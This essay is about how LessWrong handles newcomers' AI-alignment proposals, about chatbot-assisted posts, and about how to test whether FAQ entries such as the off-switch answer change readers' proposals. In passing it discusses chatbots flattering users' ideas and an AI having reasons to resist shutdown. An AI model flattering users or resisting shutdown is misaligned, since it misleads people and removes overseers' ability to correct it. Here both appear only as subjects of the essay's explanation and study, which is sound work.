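By spring 2023, LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year, and the moderators noticed that new users' posts were getting worse. In April they advised people who wanted to post about AI to read the *Superintelligence FAQ* first and make sure they understood the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. They also recommended Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and Christiano's response to it. They suggested asking questions in the latest open thread or on Stampy.

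Moderators had just started to block the most basic first posts, which they wouldn't have bothered to do if most new authors had already done the reading. One moderator reported a real but not yet overwhelming increase in people asking questions and sharing ideas that standard introductions already covered. A user in the same discussion hadn't noticed this happening regularly. They could both be right, because moderators see every first post before it goes live, while users don't see the blocked ones.

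The moderators also drafted an explanation for people whose posts they rejected. In it, they acknowledged that newcomers had understandably missed a lot, because LessWrong's core readings came to more than half a million words. Reading that much takes over 33 hours at 250 words a minute, and most of it isn't about alignment, so asking people to read one FAQ is much more realistic.

One moderator welcomed newcomers who challenge a basic assumption of the field. But the moderator thought anyone who writes that a computer can't do harm because we can just unplug it should read the existing replies, and come back when they're confident they aren't repeating the last dozen new users. Another user pointed out that not knowing the basics is sometimes fine, since a person who hasn't absorbed the usual way of thinking may take a fresh look at the problem.

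In a draft list of common mistakes, a moderator described two recurring kinds of proposal. The first is to make the AI safe by having it do nothing, which amounts to building "a very expensive rock" while other people build AIs that do things. The second is to have the AI do something that sounds helpful in English, without explaining how to make it do even approximately that. Alexander's FAQ has answers to both. The moderator admitted that the answer to the second wasn't completely settled, because at least one alignment researcher seemed to think current training methods would probably produce AIs that can do moderately complicated things on request. So someone who had read the FAQ and still made the second kind of proposal might have had a reason.

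The moderators considered sending new users to Stampy instead of letting them post, but one moderator thought its interface wasn't good enough for this. A person with an idea wants to explain it in a few paragraphs and get a response. Stampy took a one-sentence question and tried to match it to an existing one, and people had to get through about three layers before they could submit their own. The same moderator was interested in an "Argument Wiki" that would collect the arguments for and against each disputed claim and answer elementary questions, such as whether a really smart AI would realise it shouldn't be evil.

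At the top of LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, where new users can introduce themselves, the first suggested reading is a selection of posts on the site's core ideas, not an alignment FAQ. That is sensible for a site about reasoning in general, but a newcomer with a plan for safe superintelligence could read them without encountering the standard objections to that plan.

### The rejection message

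LessWrong's moderators review the first post or comment from every new user. If they reject it, they can select one or more standard reasons, and the author gets a longer explanation of each. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, an announcement from spring 2023, gives the wording of several, including one called "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content".

In that message, the moderators say that AI has drawn many new users to the site and that they now accept only posts that meet a high standard. They look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or work that builds on earlier discussion. They suggest that the author read more and link to LessWrong's "AI Intro Material" tag, which collects introductory posts. Some copies of the message also invite the author to ask questions in the latest AI thread.

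The link leads to a list of posts, so an author who proposed an off switch still has to find the one about off switches. The moderators often add a personal note, which could solve this, but they have little time to write one. Linking to the relevant entry would take them only a few seconds if they kept the common entries ready.

Authors may also have spent weeks on a proposal before they learn that there is something to read. LessWrong shows warnings to people writing their first post, so some of them get advice earlier.

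Another standard reason, "Not addressing relevant prior discussion", covers posts whose authors overlook arguments that most LessWrong readers already know, or argue against a position without making clear who holds it. This is the moderators' closest record of authors who haven't read the earlier discussion, although a tick shows only that an author didn't mention it.

Anyone can read the rejected posts and comments, usually with the reasons for rejection, on the site's moderation page. The moderators made them public so that users could check their judgement. They also hoped the list would show nervous newcomers that the bar was lower than they feared. One commenter who looked found crackpot theories, an article in Chinese, and a video message to Yudkowsky. The commenter thought that an occasional basic question was a useful reminder to write or update an FAQ, but that too many would go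 unanswered or get answers only from other enthusiastic beginners.

### Some individual newcomers

One reader who didn't follow AI safety closely complained on LessWrong that the argument had started to sound like "Assume the machine is out to get us", with an unstoppable "I Win" button. They said it would be great to have an "AI Doom FAQ" for "newbies and dilettantes". Someone sent them a link to Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, which was by then several years old. The reader called it an excellent primer and hoped Alexander would revisit it.

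This person wanted an FAQ and was already on the site that hosts one, but hadn't found it. The title may be part of the reason, since they didn't use the word "superintelligence" to describe what they were looking for. They were happy to read it once they had the link.

Other newcomers want feedback on their own ideas, which an FAQ can't give them. In *Issue with AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a newcomer described their trouble getting an idea published on LessWrong. They mainly wanted feedback, so they didn't want to put it on a personal blog. They were willing to hear that they were a "nut job", as long as somebody explained it at a level they could follow. They also wondered how many other users had been turned away in the same way.

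*An Unconventional Approach to AI Alignment* likewise asks for a short verdict from an expert on whether to continue or drop the project. The post links to a longer article about "growing" an aligned superintelligence "from infancy". Judging by that phrase, Miles's 2017 video on why we can't just raise an AI like a child would have been a good place to start, but someone who had watched it might still reasonably want to know whether their version avoids the problem.

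At least one newcomer prepared before posting, though their first contribution was about the site's rules rather than alignment. In this open letter about the rejection of posts written by chatbots, the new member explained that they had been working through the suggested reading and, during a break, had read the moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn what the site wouldn't accept.

The question threads reach another sort of newcomer, since their organisers told people not to worry about searching first. This doesn't really conflict with the moderators' advice, because a one-line question takes very little time to read, whereas a 5,000-word proposal that repeats an old idea can waste an hour of somebody's time.

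### Counting the rejected posts

Since the rejected posts are public, one test is to count how many of them cite or answer one of the FAQs. In a first look at ten rejection notices from LessWrong, moderators cited suspected or evident chatbot use in at least seven and objected to the quality of the AI content in four. One post got both complaints.

Six of the ten posts have an opening that can be checked for citations, and none of those openings mentions Alexander's FAQ, Arbital, AISafety.info or Miles. But only two or three of these six posts seem to propose or dispute anything about alignment. *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity?* argues that intelligence arises from connections, and that this should change how people approach AGI. *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI* is a polite reply to an earlier rejection, and the moderators rejected it too. *Ok/OR;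 Supra Causal Non-Linear Reality Authorship* begins with somebody offering the universe a deal in January 1991, so it is not surprising that it doesn't link to the *Superintelligence FAQ*.

A count of citations in openings misses any that appear further down, and even a full count would miss sources that people read but didn't cite. *The Eudaimonic Mesh*, by a former enterprise architect, proposes several superintelligences whose virtues balance each other, and presents this as better than "a brittle rule set". The objection that rules are brittle is close to the standard reply to people who want to give an AI rules. The author may have read it in one of the FAQs, heard it on a podcast, got it from a chatbot or thought of it alone.

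### Why such a count misleads

Even if someone solved these problems and found out exactly what every author had read, conclusions about newcomers in general could still be badly wrong, because people who read the answers may be less likely to post.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 newcomers, 600 have read the answers. If 4% of these readers post a proposal, compared with 10% of the others, readers will write 24 posts and the rest will write 40. Only 24 of the 64 people who post, or 37.5%, will have read the answers, compared with 60% of the whole group.

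The moderators then make the difference larger. Suppose they reject half of the readers' posts and nine-tenths of the others.

| | Newcomers | Post a proposal | Rejected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have read the answers | 600 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Haven't read them | 400 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Share who have read them | 60% | 37.5% | 25% | 75% |

Looking only at rejected posts would suggest that a quarter of newcomers read the answers, while looking only at published posts would suggest that three-quarters do. If only half of the rejected newcomers who had read the answers cited them, six of the 48 rejected posts would contain a citation. A random sample of six rejected posts would then contain no citations more than 40% of the time. Finding no citations in the openings of six posts is therefore compatible with most newcomers having read the answers.

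The error can also go the other way, because reading about alignment might make people more eager to contribute. If 10% of readers and 4% of non-readers posted, readers would write 60 posts and non-readers 16, so 79% of authors would have read the answers.

The share of authors who have read the answers is therefore not much use unless we know how likely readers and non-readers are to post. Suppose that share is 37.5%. If readers are a tenth as likely to post as other newcomers, about 86% of all newcomers have read the answers. If both groups are equally likely to post, 37.5% have. If readers are two and a half times as likely to post, about 19% have.

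The first example also doesn't show that reading the answers stops people from posting weak proposals. The 600 readers may be more cautious people who look things up before they speak and would have posted weak proposals at a rate of 4% anyway.

### Ideas developed with a chatbot

Since 2025, newcomers have often discussed their ideas at length with a chatbot before any person sees them. In July 2025, Raemon, in *Raemon's Shortform*, estimated that LessWrong got 10 to 20 new users a day who had written themselves up as a case study, usually of some "emergent" and "recursive" process they had discovered in conversation with a language model. By another moderator's figures, the recent average was nearer eight a day, up from less than one. Those figures excluded comments, of which there had been another 80 in the previous month. Raemon's impression was that the moderators rejected more than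 half of new users, and probably more than three-quarters, for submitting what they call "LLM slop" (low-quality text from a large language model).

Chatbots may be sending newcomers to LessWrong. A commenter spent twenty minutes asking several of them where to post this sort of discovery, and every one included LessWrong in its suggestions. This was a quick check, not a proper survey, but it suggests that newcomers can arrive at the forum with an idea without having seen an FAQ.

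Raemon asked for a post that would talk such people out of their beliefs, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* appeared the same month. It's mainly for people who think their chatbot has become conscious, but one of the warning signs it lists is that the user and the chatbot have discovered a new framework for AI alignment. The writer explains that developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to give replies that people rate highly. If the model can infer from a user's wording that they hope to be a serious researcher with a breakthrough, it will respond as an assistant would in a film about their success, whether or not the idea is any good.

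The writer also thinks that chatbots are good at the basics of almost every field and unreliable near its frontier. If so, a chatbot could be an excellent way to find out that your proposal is old. Most of the standard replies have been online for a decade, and any recent model can probably explain them. But a chatbot will probably just develop your plan unless you ask for objections.

In September 2025, eggsyntax, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, offered a more practical set of checks:

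1. Give a document about the idea to a different, up-to-date chatbot, with memory turned off. Don't reveal that the idea is yours. Ask whether it is valid and whether it is new, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the reply.
2. State a specific hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong, publish your prediction in advance, and run the experiment.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version you can and ask people politely for feedback.

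The first check is well suited to "why not just" proposals, because asking whether an idea is new prompts the chatbot to name earlier versions. One commenter noted that the post had little on related work, and said that asking a chatbot for it had been one of their most productive questions. eggsyntax also warns against taking a critical reply back to the original chatbot, because it will probably persuade you that the criticism is wrong. The second check is much harder to apply, because nobody can run an experiment on whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off. The nearest substitute for such an argument is to look for the best published reply and try to answer it.

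People who still aren't convinced can follow eggsyntax's suggestion to look through LessWrong's page of rejected posts for ones like their own. Someone who finds ten other "recursive" frameworks there, all by people who thought theirs was unique, may learn more from that than from an explanation of why chatbots flatter people.

LessWrong has also changed its rules. Its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, let established users write with a chatbot's help if they added significant value and vouched for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. According to a note on the policy, first-time writers may not use any AI text. In August 2025, when the moderators rejected Deckard's *Why Scaling Creates "Out-of-Nowhere" Jumps* (2025), they wrote that new users had "inundated" the site with work, much of it written by chatbots.

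A commenter on the policy assumed that people who write such posts "haven't read the FAQ before posting", meaning the site's own guidance. They thought that just making sure new authors read *something* about what LessWrong values would help a great deal. They proposed requiring this reading before each of a new user's first three posts or so, even if users could click past it. It would include a ready-made prompt for getting honest criticism from a chatbot, so that people could get feedback on an idea without publishing it.

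LessWrong's current rules on chatbot text date from March 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors must put text written by a language model in a labelled block, and software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled chatbot text. Authors may still write up facts and arguments they found or developed with a chatbot, as long as they use their own words. The moderators have these rules because readers treat a sentence as evidence of what its author thinks, and an author who didn't write the sentence may not be able to defend it.

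These rules don't address old ideas. A newcomer who spends a month developing an off-switch proposal with a chatbot and then describes it in their own words has followed them fully. Moderators will judge the post by the same quality standard as before.

The posts have also become harder to judge. About eight months after his first estimate, Raemon reported that the "awakened" chatbots had become much less common. People who had spent months on machine learning experiments with a chatbot had taken their place. Many admitted they weren't experts but had made a reasonable effort to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance, and the moderators sometimes disagreed about whether one was legitimate.

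Chatbots make the rejected posts even less useful for estimating how many newcomers read the answers, because they let someone write a long proposal in an afternoon. Suppose this doubled the posting rate of the 400 hypothetical newcomers who hadn't read the answers, from 10% to 20%. They would write 80 posts instead of 40, and the share of authors who had read the answers would fall from 37.5% to 23%, even though just as many newcomers had read them.

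Asking authors whether they read the FAQ may not help much. The Effective Altruism Forum used to rely on users to disclose their use of AI. In July 2026 it began labeling posts automatically, because some users had disclosed far more than they needed to, while others claimed to have substantially edited text they had barely changed. People who want their post published would be similarly tempted to say they had read the FAQ.

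### An experiment that would settle more

LessWrong could get a much better answer by showing the relevant entry to a random half of new authors before they submit. Random assignment spreads cautious and careless people evenly between the two groups, so if fewer people in the group that saw an entry submit an old proposal, the entry is very probably the reason.

The experiment could work like this:

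1. A new user starts a draft about AI alignment and writes a short summary of the idea.
2. Software compares the summary with the available entries, in much the way that AISafety.info's chatbot searches its collection, and finds the closest one.
3. For half of the authors, chosen at random, the editor displays that entry and asks how their idea differs from the ones it discusses. The other half see only the warnings that LessWrong already gives new users.
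4. Someone who doesn't know which group an author was in reads each submitted post and decides whether an existing entry already answers it.
5. The moderators compare the groups, counting everyone who started a draft.

Counting repeated proposals only among submitted posts can hide an entry's effect. Suppose 400 authors start drafts in each of two groups. Without an entry, 320 submit a post, and 160 of those posts repeat an old proposal. With an entry, 250 submit a post and 120 repeat an old proposal. The share of submitted posts that are repeats barely changes, from 50% to 48%, but the share of all authors who submit a repeat falls from 40% to 30%. The entry helped mainly by persuading people to abandon their drafts, and those people don't appear among the submitted posts.

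The moderators should compare everyone who was due to see an entry with everyone who wasn't, even if some of the first group skipped it. Leaving out those who skipped it would again bias the comparison, since the people left in that group would be the careful ones.

With 400 authors in each group, the experiment would have about an 85% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the usual significance threshold. If five suitable authors started a draft each day, the experiment would take a little over five months. It might take much longer if most new users kept submitting chatbot text, because the moderators would reject those posts regardless of what the authors had read.

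The people who maintain these resources should also keep track of the good posts. An entry that discourages ten people from proposing a stop button might not be worth it if it also discourages one person with a fresh view of the problem from proposing something original.

This design tests whether an entry changes what people submit. To find out how many people had already read one, LessWrong could wait until the group that saw no entry had submitted, then ask them which of several introductions they knew. The list should include an invented title, to give some idea of how many people claim to have read things they haven't. A question about the content would be another check. In 2023 a LessWrong user was trying to build an automatic test of whether people had absorbed the site's core readings, though another user expected such tests to measure whether people could talk as if they understood.

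A third group, newcomers who want a response to their own plan, could get objections to their draft instead of a ready-made entry. In *gwern's Shortform*, gwern suggests "virtual comments", in which a language model imitates LessWrong users with different views and gives the author feedback on a draft. The model would process a large body of text once and reuse the result for every draft, which would take much less computation than starting again each time. These comments might be wrong more often than entries checked by a person, so it would be worth comparing the two.

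None of this would count the people who read an entry, saw the flaw in their idea and never started a draft. AISafety.info is better placed to find them because it already surveys its readers. The team could add two questions: "Did you come here with an idea of your own?" and "Do you still think it would work?"

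## Testing whether the answers inform or persuade readers

An answer may persuade a reader that their idea wouldn't work, but the reader may not be able to explain why, and their next idea may have the same flaw. Anyone testing an answer therefore needs to measure three outcomes separately: whether readers can restate the argument, whether they change their minds, and whether their next proposal avoids the known flaw.

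Only better proposals from readers show that an entry saves discussion time, because readers can understand an entry or be persuaded by it and still repeat the mistake it addresses. One reader of the entry about the program that calculates pi might correctly explain why it would resist an off switch, yet still think nobody will ever build such a program. Another might finish the entry frightened of AI but unable to say why. Either might then suggest hiding the switch, and a moderator would have to explain the problem again.

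The studies below all used material similar to Arbital, the *Superintelligence FAQ*, AISafety.info and Miles's videos, rather than those resources themselves. Most measured whether people changed their minds.

### Machine-learning researchers

The best-known study is small and dates from 2022. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked about 28 researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt best and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI least. They generally preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience to philosophical ones.

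None of the three ratings measures whether readers changed their minds. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts contain very little about AI risk, so a researcher could agree with them and carry on as before. One suggested asking "how much did this change your mind?" instead. The researchers also all went through the material in the same order and knew who had written it, so some of the ratings may reflect an author's reputation.

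*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured people's beliefs before and after they read a passage. The 111 participants, mostly academic AI researchers, rated nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% agreed with before reading anything. Each participant then read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read.

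This is weak evidence that reading doesn't help. Only 87 people got past the passage, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, average answers about the off switch would have to differ by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A useful entry could easily have a smaller effect.

Field also found that only 15% of participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AIs more capable than people) thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and his experiment didn't show that reading changes sceptics' minds.

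### The public

Members of the public seem to change their views more easily, sometimes after seeing hardly any argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a few opening lines. In two of the experiments, they rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw no headlines. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, which describes a dissertation study of 1,200 Americans, identifies fear and a credible message as key to raising people's sense of risk. If readers' views shifted in a similar way after they read an entry, an editor couldn't tell from the shift alone whether they had followed the reasoning or just got scared.

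Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes an earlier study in which Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch people one of ten news articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they guessed that the researcher wanted them to. Georgiadis also counted any increase as a success and treated a decrease as no effect, so small random changes in people's answers would make an article look effective.

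In the main round of the poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), 500 Americans estimated the risk, each read one argument, and then estimated the risk again. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, with an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the increases would suggest that the arguments persuaded one person in five. But if people were equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 100 to 75 would still occur about one time in fifteen.

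AI Impacts also told some participants that they would see an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then showed them a fake one, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. This argument ranked third out of eleven for how compelling people found it, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 yet cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but a "yes" doesn't show that they could restate it.

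Hou, Hao and colleagues did check comprehension in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They gave 100 people excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, with a short quiz after each, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. After reading, the remaining 97 had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on loss of human control, the topic closest to the off switch, was inconclusive. Participants rated different statements about control before and after reading, so the difference in wording could have hidden a real change. For an editor testing an entry, the quiz scores would also be a useful result, because they would show how many readers didn't understand it.

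Another 718 people in the same study read neutral articles about AI, with or without language that made the systems sound human. The humanizing language made little difference to their views, so editors would probably gain more by revising an entry's arguments than its vocabulary.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the study closest to the four resources. Soares, who also wrote for Arbital, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents stayed in the same band.

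Nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject moved up, and none moved down. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down, and none moved up. This fits the idea that introductions mostly affect newcomers. But Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, there was no comparison group, and forty people answered only the first survey.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports an even larger effect from a pilot with 100 people. After a three-minute explainer about superintelligence, 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. This measure suited Wilson's goal of influencing opinion, but it doesn't show what readers understood.

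| Study | People | Material | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and Burns | About 28 | Eight introductions to AI safety | The other introductions | Liking, agreement, informativeness |
| Field | 111, of whom 87 got past the reading | One of four passages | An article without AGI | Agreement with nine statements |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Five headlines with opening lines | No headlines | Views on risks and benefits |
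| Otto | 500 | One of ten articles or videos | None | Estimated risk of extinction |
| AI Impacts | About 570 in four polls | One short argument | An argument about music | Estimated risk, how compelling |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Three articles on AI's dangers | None for this part | Views on five topics, after a quiz |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A talk and discussion | None | Estimated risk, confidence, priority |

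### Should an answer persuade?

Some readers object to measuring persuasion at all, because these resources argue for a conclusion that may be wrong. A commenter on the study by Gates and Burns saw "a risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work, and wanted more effort to find out why knowledgeable researchers disagreed. On LessWrong, another commenter was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments because they convince people. Under the LessWrong copy of *Paper Summary*, someone planning a similar project didn't want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out".

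Measuring persuasion would also reward bad editing. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* usefully gives counterarguments under each argument. When the first poll included them, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them and twelve didn't change theirs. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Nobody assigned people to the two versions at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. But an editor who aimed only to persuade would delete the counterarguments. One commenter suggested the better option of following each counterargument with a reply.

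*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about existential risk won't build the public movement its authors want. An FAQ can't avoid discussing that risk directly, even if a campaign should, because its readers have come to ask about it.

One answer to the complaint is that an entry serves readers well if they can state both sides afterwards, whichever side they take. For the off switch, they should be able to explain why a system with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown, and why a system trained on human writing might have stronger reasons to allow it. An editor can test this by asking a reader to summarise both sides, then having a supporter and a sceptic each mark the summary of their own side. This would at least catch an entry that misrepresents the sceptics, but not a reader who summarises both sides well and still proposes a hidden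 off switch.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how chatbots change people's views with the changes seen in deliberative polls, in which people give their views before and after discussing an issue with each other. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed political issues or AI policy with one of six language models, for ten minutes on average. Of those who discussed AI policy, 43.8% said the conversation had changed their views. Comparing the changes with a deliberative poll is fairer than counting how many people changed their minds, but an editor would need a poll on the same question, and few recurring objections are likely to have one.

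### A test for one entry

A maintainer can measure proposals directly without waiting for a forum to run a randomised test on its new authors. For the entry on the off switch, it could work like this:

1. Recruit people who haven't read about alignment. Ask them: "Suppose a company builds an AI far more capable than people. How would you make sure we could always switch it off?" They write a few sentences.
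2. Give them the entry to read.
3. Ask the same question again. They can keep their proposal, change it or withdraw it.
4. Have a helper replace words that readers probably learned from the entry, such as "corrigible", and shuffle all the proposals together.
5. Ask two judges, working separately, whether each proposal meets the standard objection that the system would have a reason to prevent shutdown. A third judge settles any disagreements.
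6. Compare the share of flawed proposals before and after reading.

A proposal can meet the objection without its author agreeing with the entry. The judges should pass a serious argument that the system would have stronger reasons to allow shutdown, but not a bare promise that the AI "won't resist". They should also guess whether each proposal was written before or after the reading. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

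The maintainer should count withdrawn proposals as no longer flawed but report them separately, in case people were just tired of writing. Hou and colleagues used a similar method, collecting short pieces of writing before and after their articles. They used a language model to count the phrases that made AI sound human, then checked the counts.

Suppose 60% of proposals are flawed before reading and 40% afterwards. The number of readers needed depends on how many of them switch in each direction. If *s* is the share who switch either way and *d* is the net fall (here 0.2), then for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the maintainer needs about

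*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*²

| Design and assumptions | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| Same readers before and after; 20% improve and nobody gets worse | 37 |
| Same readers; 30% improve and 10% get worse | 77 |
| Same readers; second proposals unrelated to first ones, so 36% improve and 16% get worse | 100 |
| As in the row above, but judges mark one proposal in ten wrongly | 155 |
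| Two random groups, one with an unrelated entry; 60% and 40% flawed afterwards | 194 |
| Two random groups; 55% and 40% flawed afterwards | 346 |

A hundred readers is therefore a sensible number for a first test with reliable judges. About a fifth of Field's participants dropped out before the final part, so the maintainer should recruit around 130. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50. At that rate, the test would cost about $2,100, roughly as much as two to four new answers.

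The main weakness of the before-and-after design is that people may improve just by thinking about the question again. The designs in the last two rows control for this by giving half the readers an unrelated entry of the same length. If a second attempt alone lowers the share of flawed proposals from 60% to 55%, the entry accounts for only 15 points of the 20-point drop, and the test needs 346 people.

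A maintainer could also ask readers again a month later. Otto mentions earlier research that found about half the effect of such material lasted. If the share of flawed proposals rose back from 40% to 50%, the test would need about 390 readers to detect the remaining drop, again assuming that each person's two proposals are unrelated.

Even with far fewer readers, the editor can learn from the flawed proposals they still make after reading the entry. If ten out of twenty readers propose hiding the button, the entry needs a sentence explaining why that fails, and the editor can test the new version on the next twenty.
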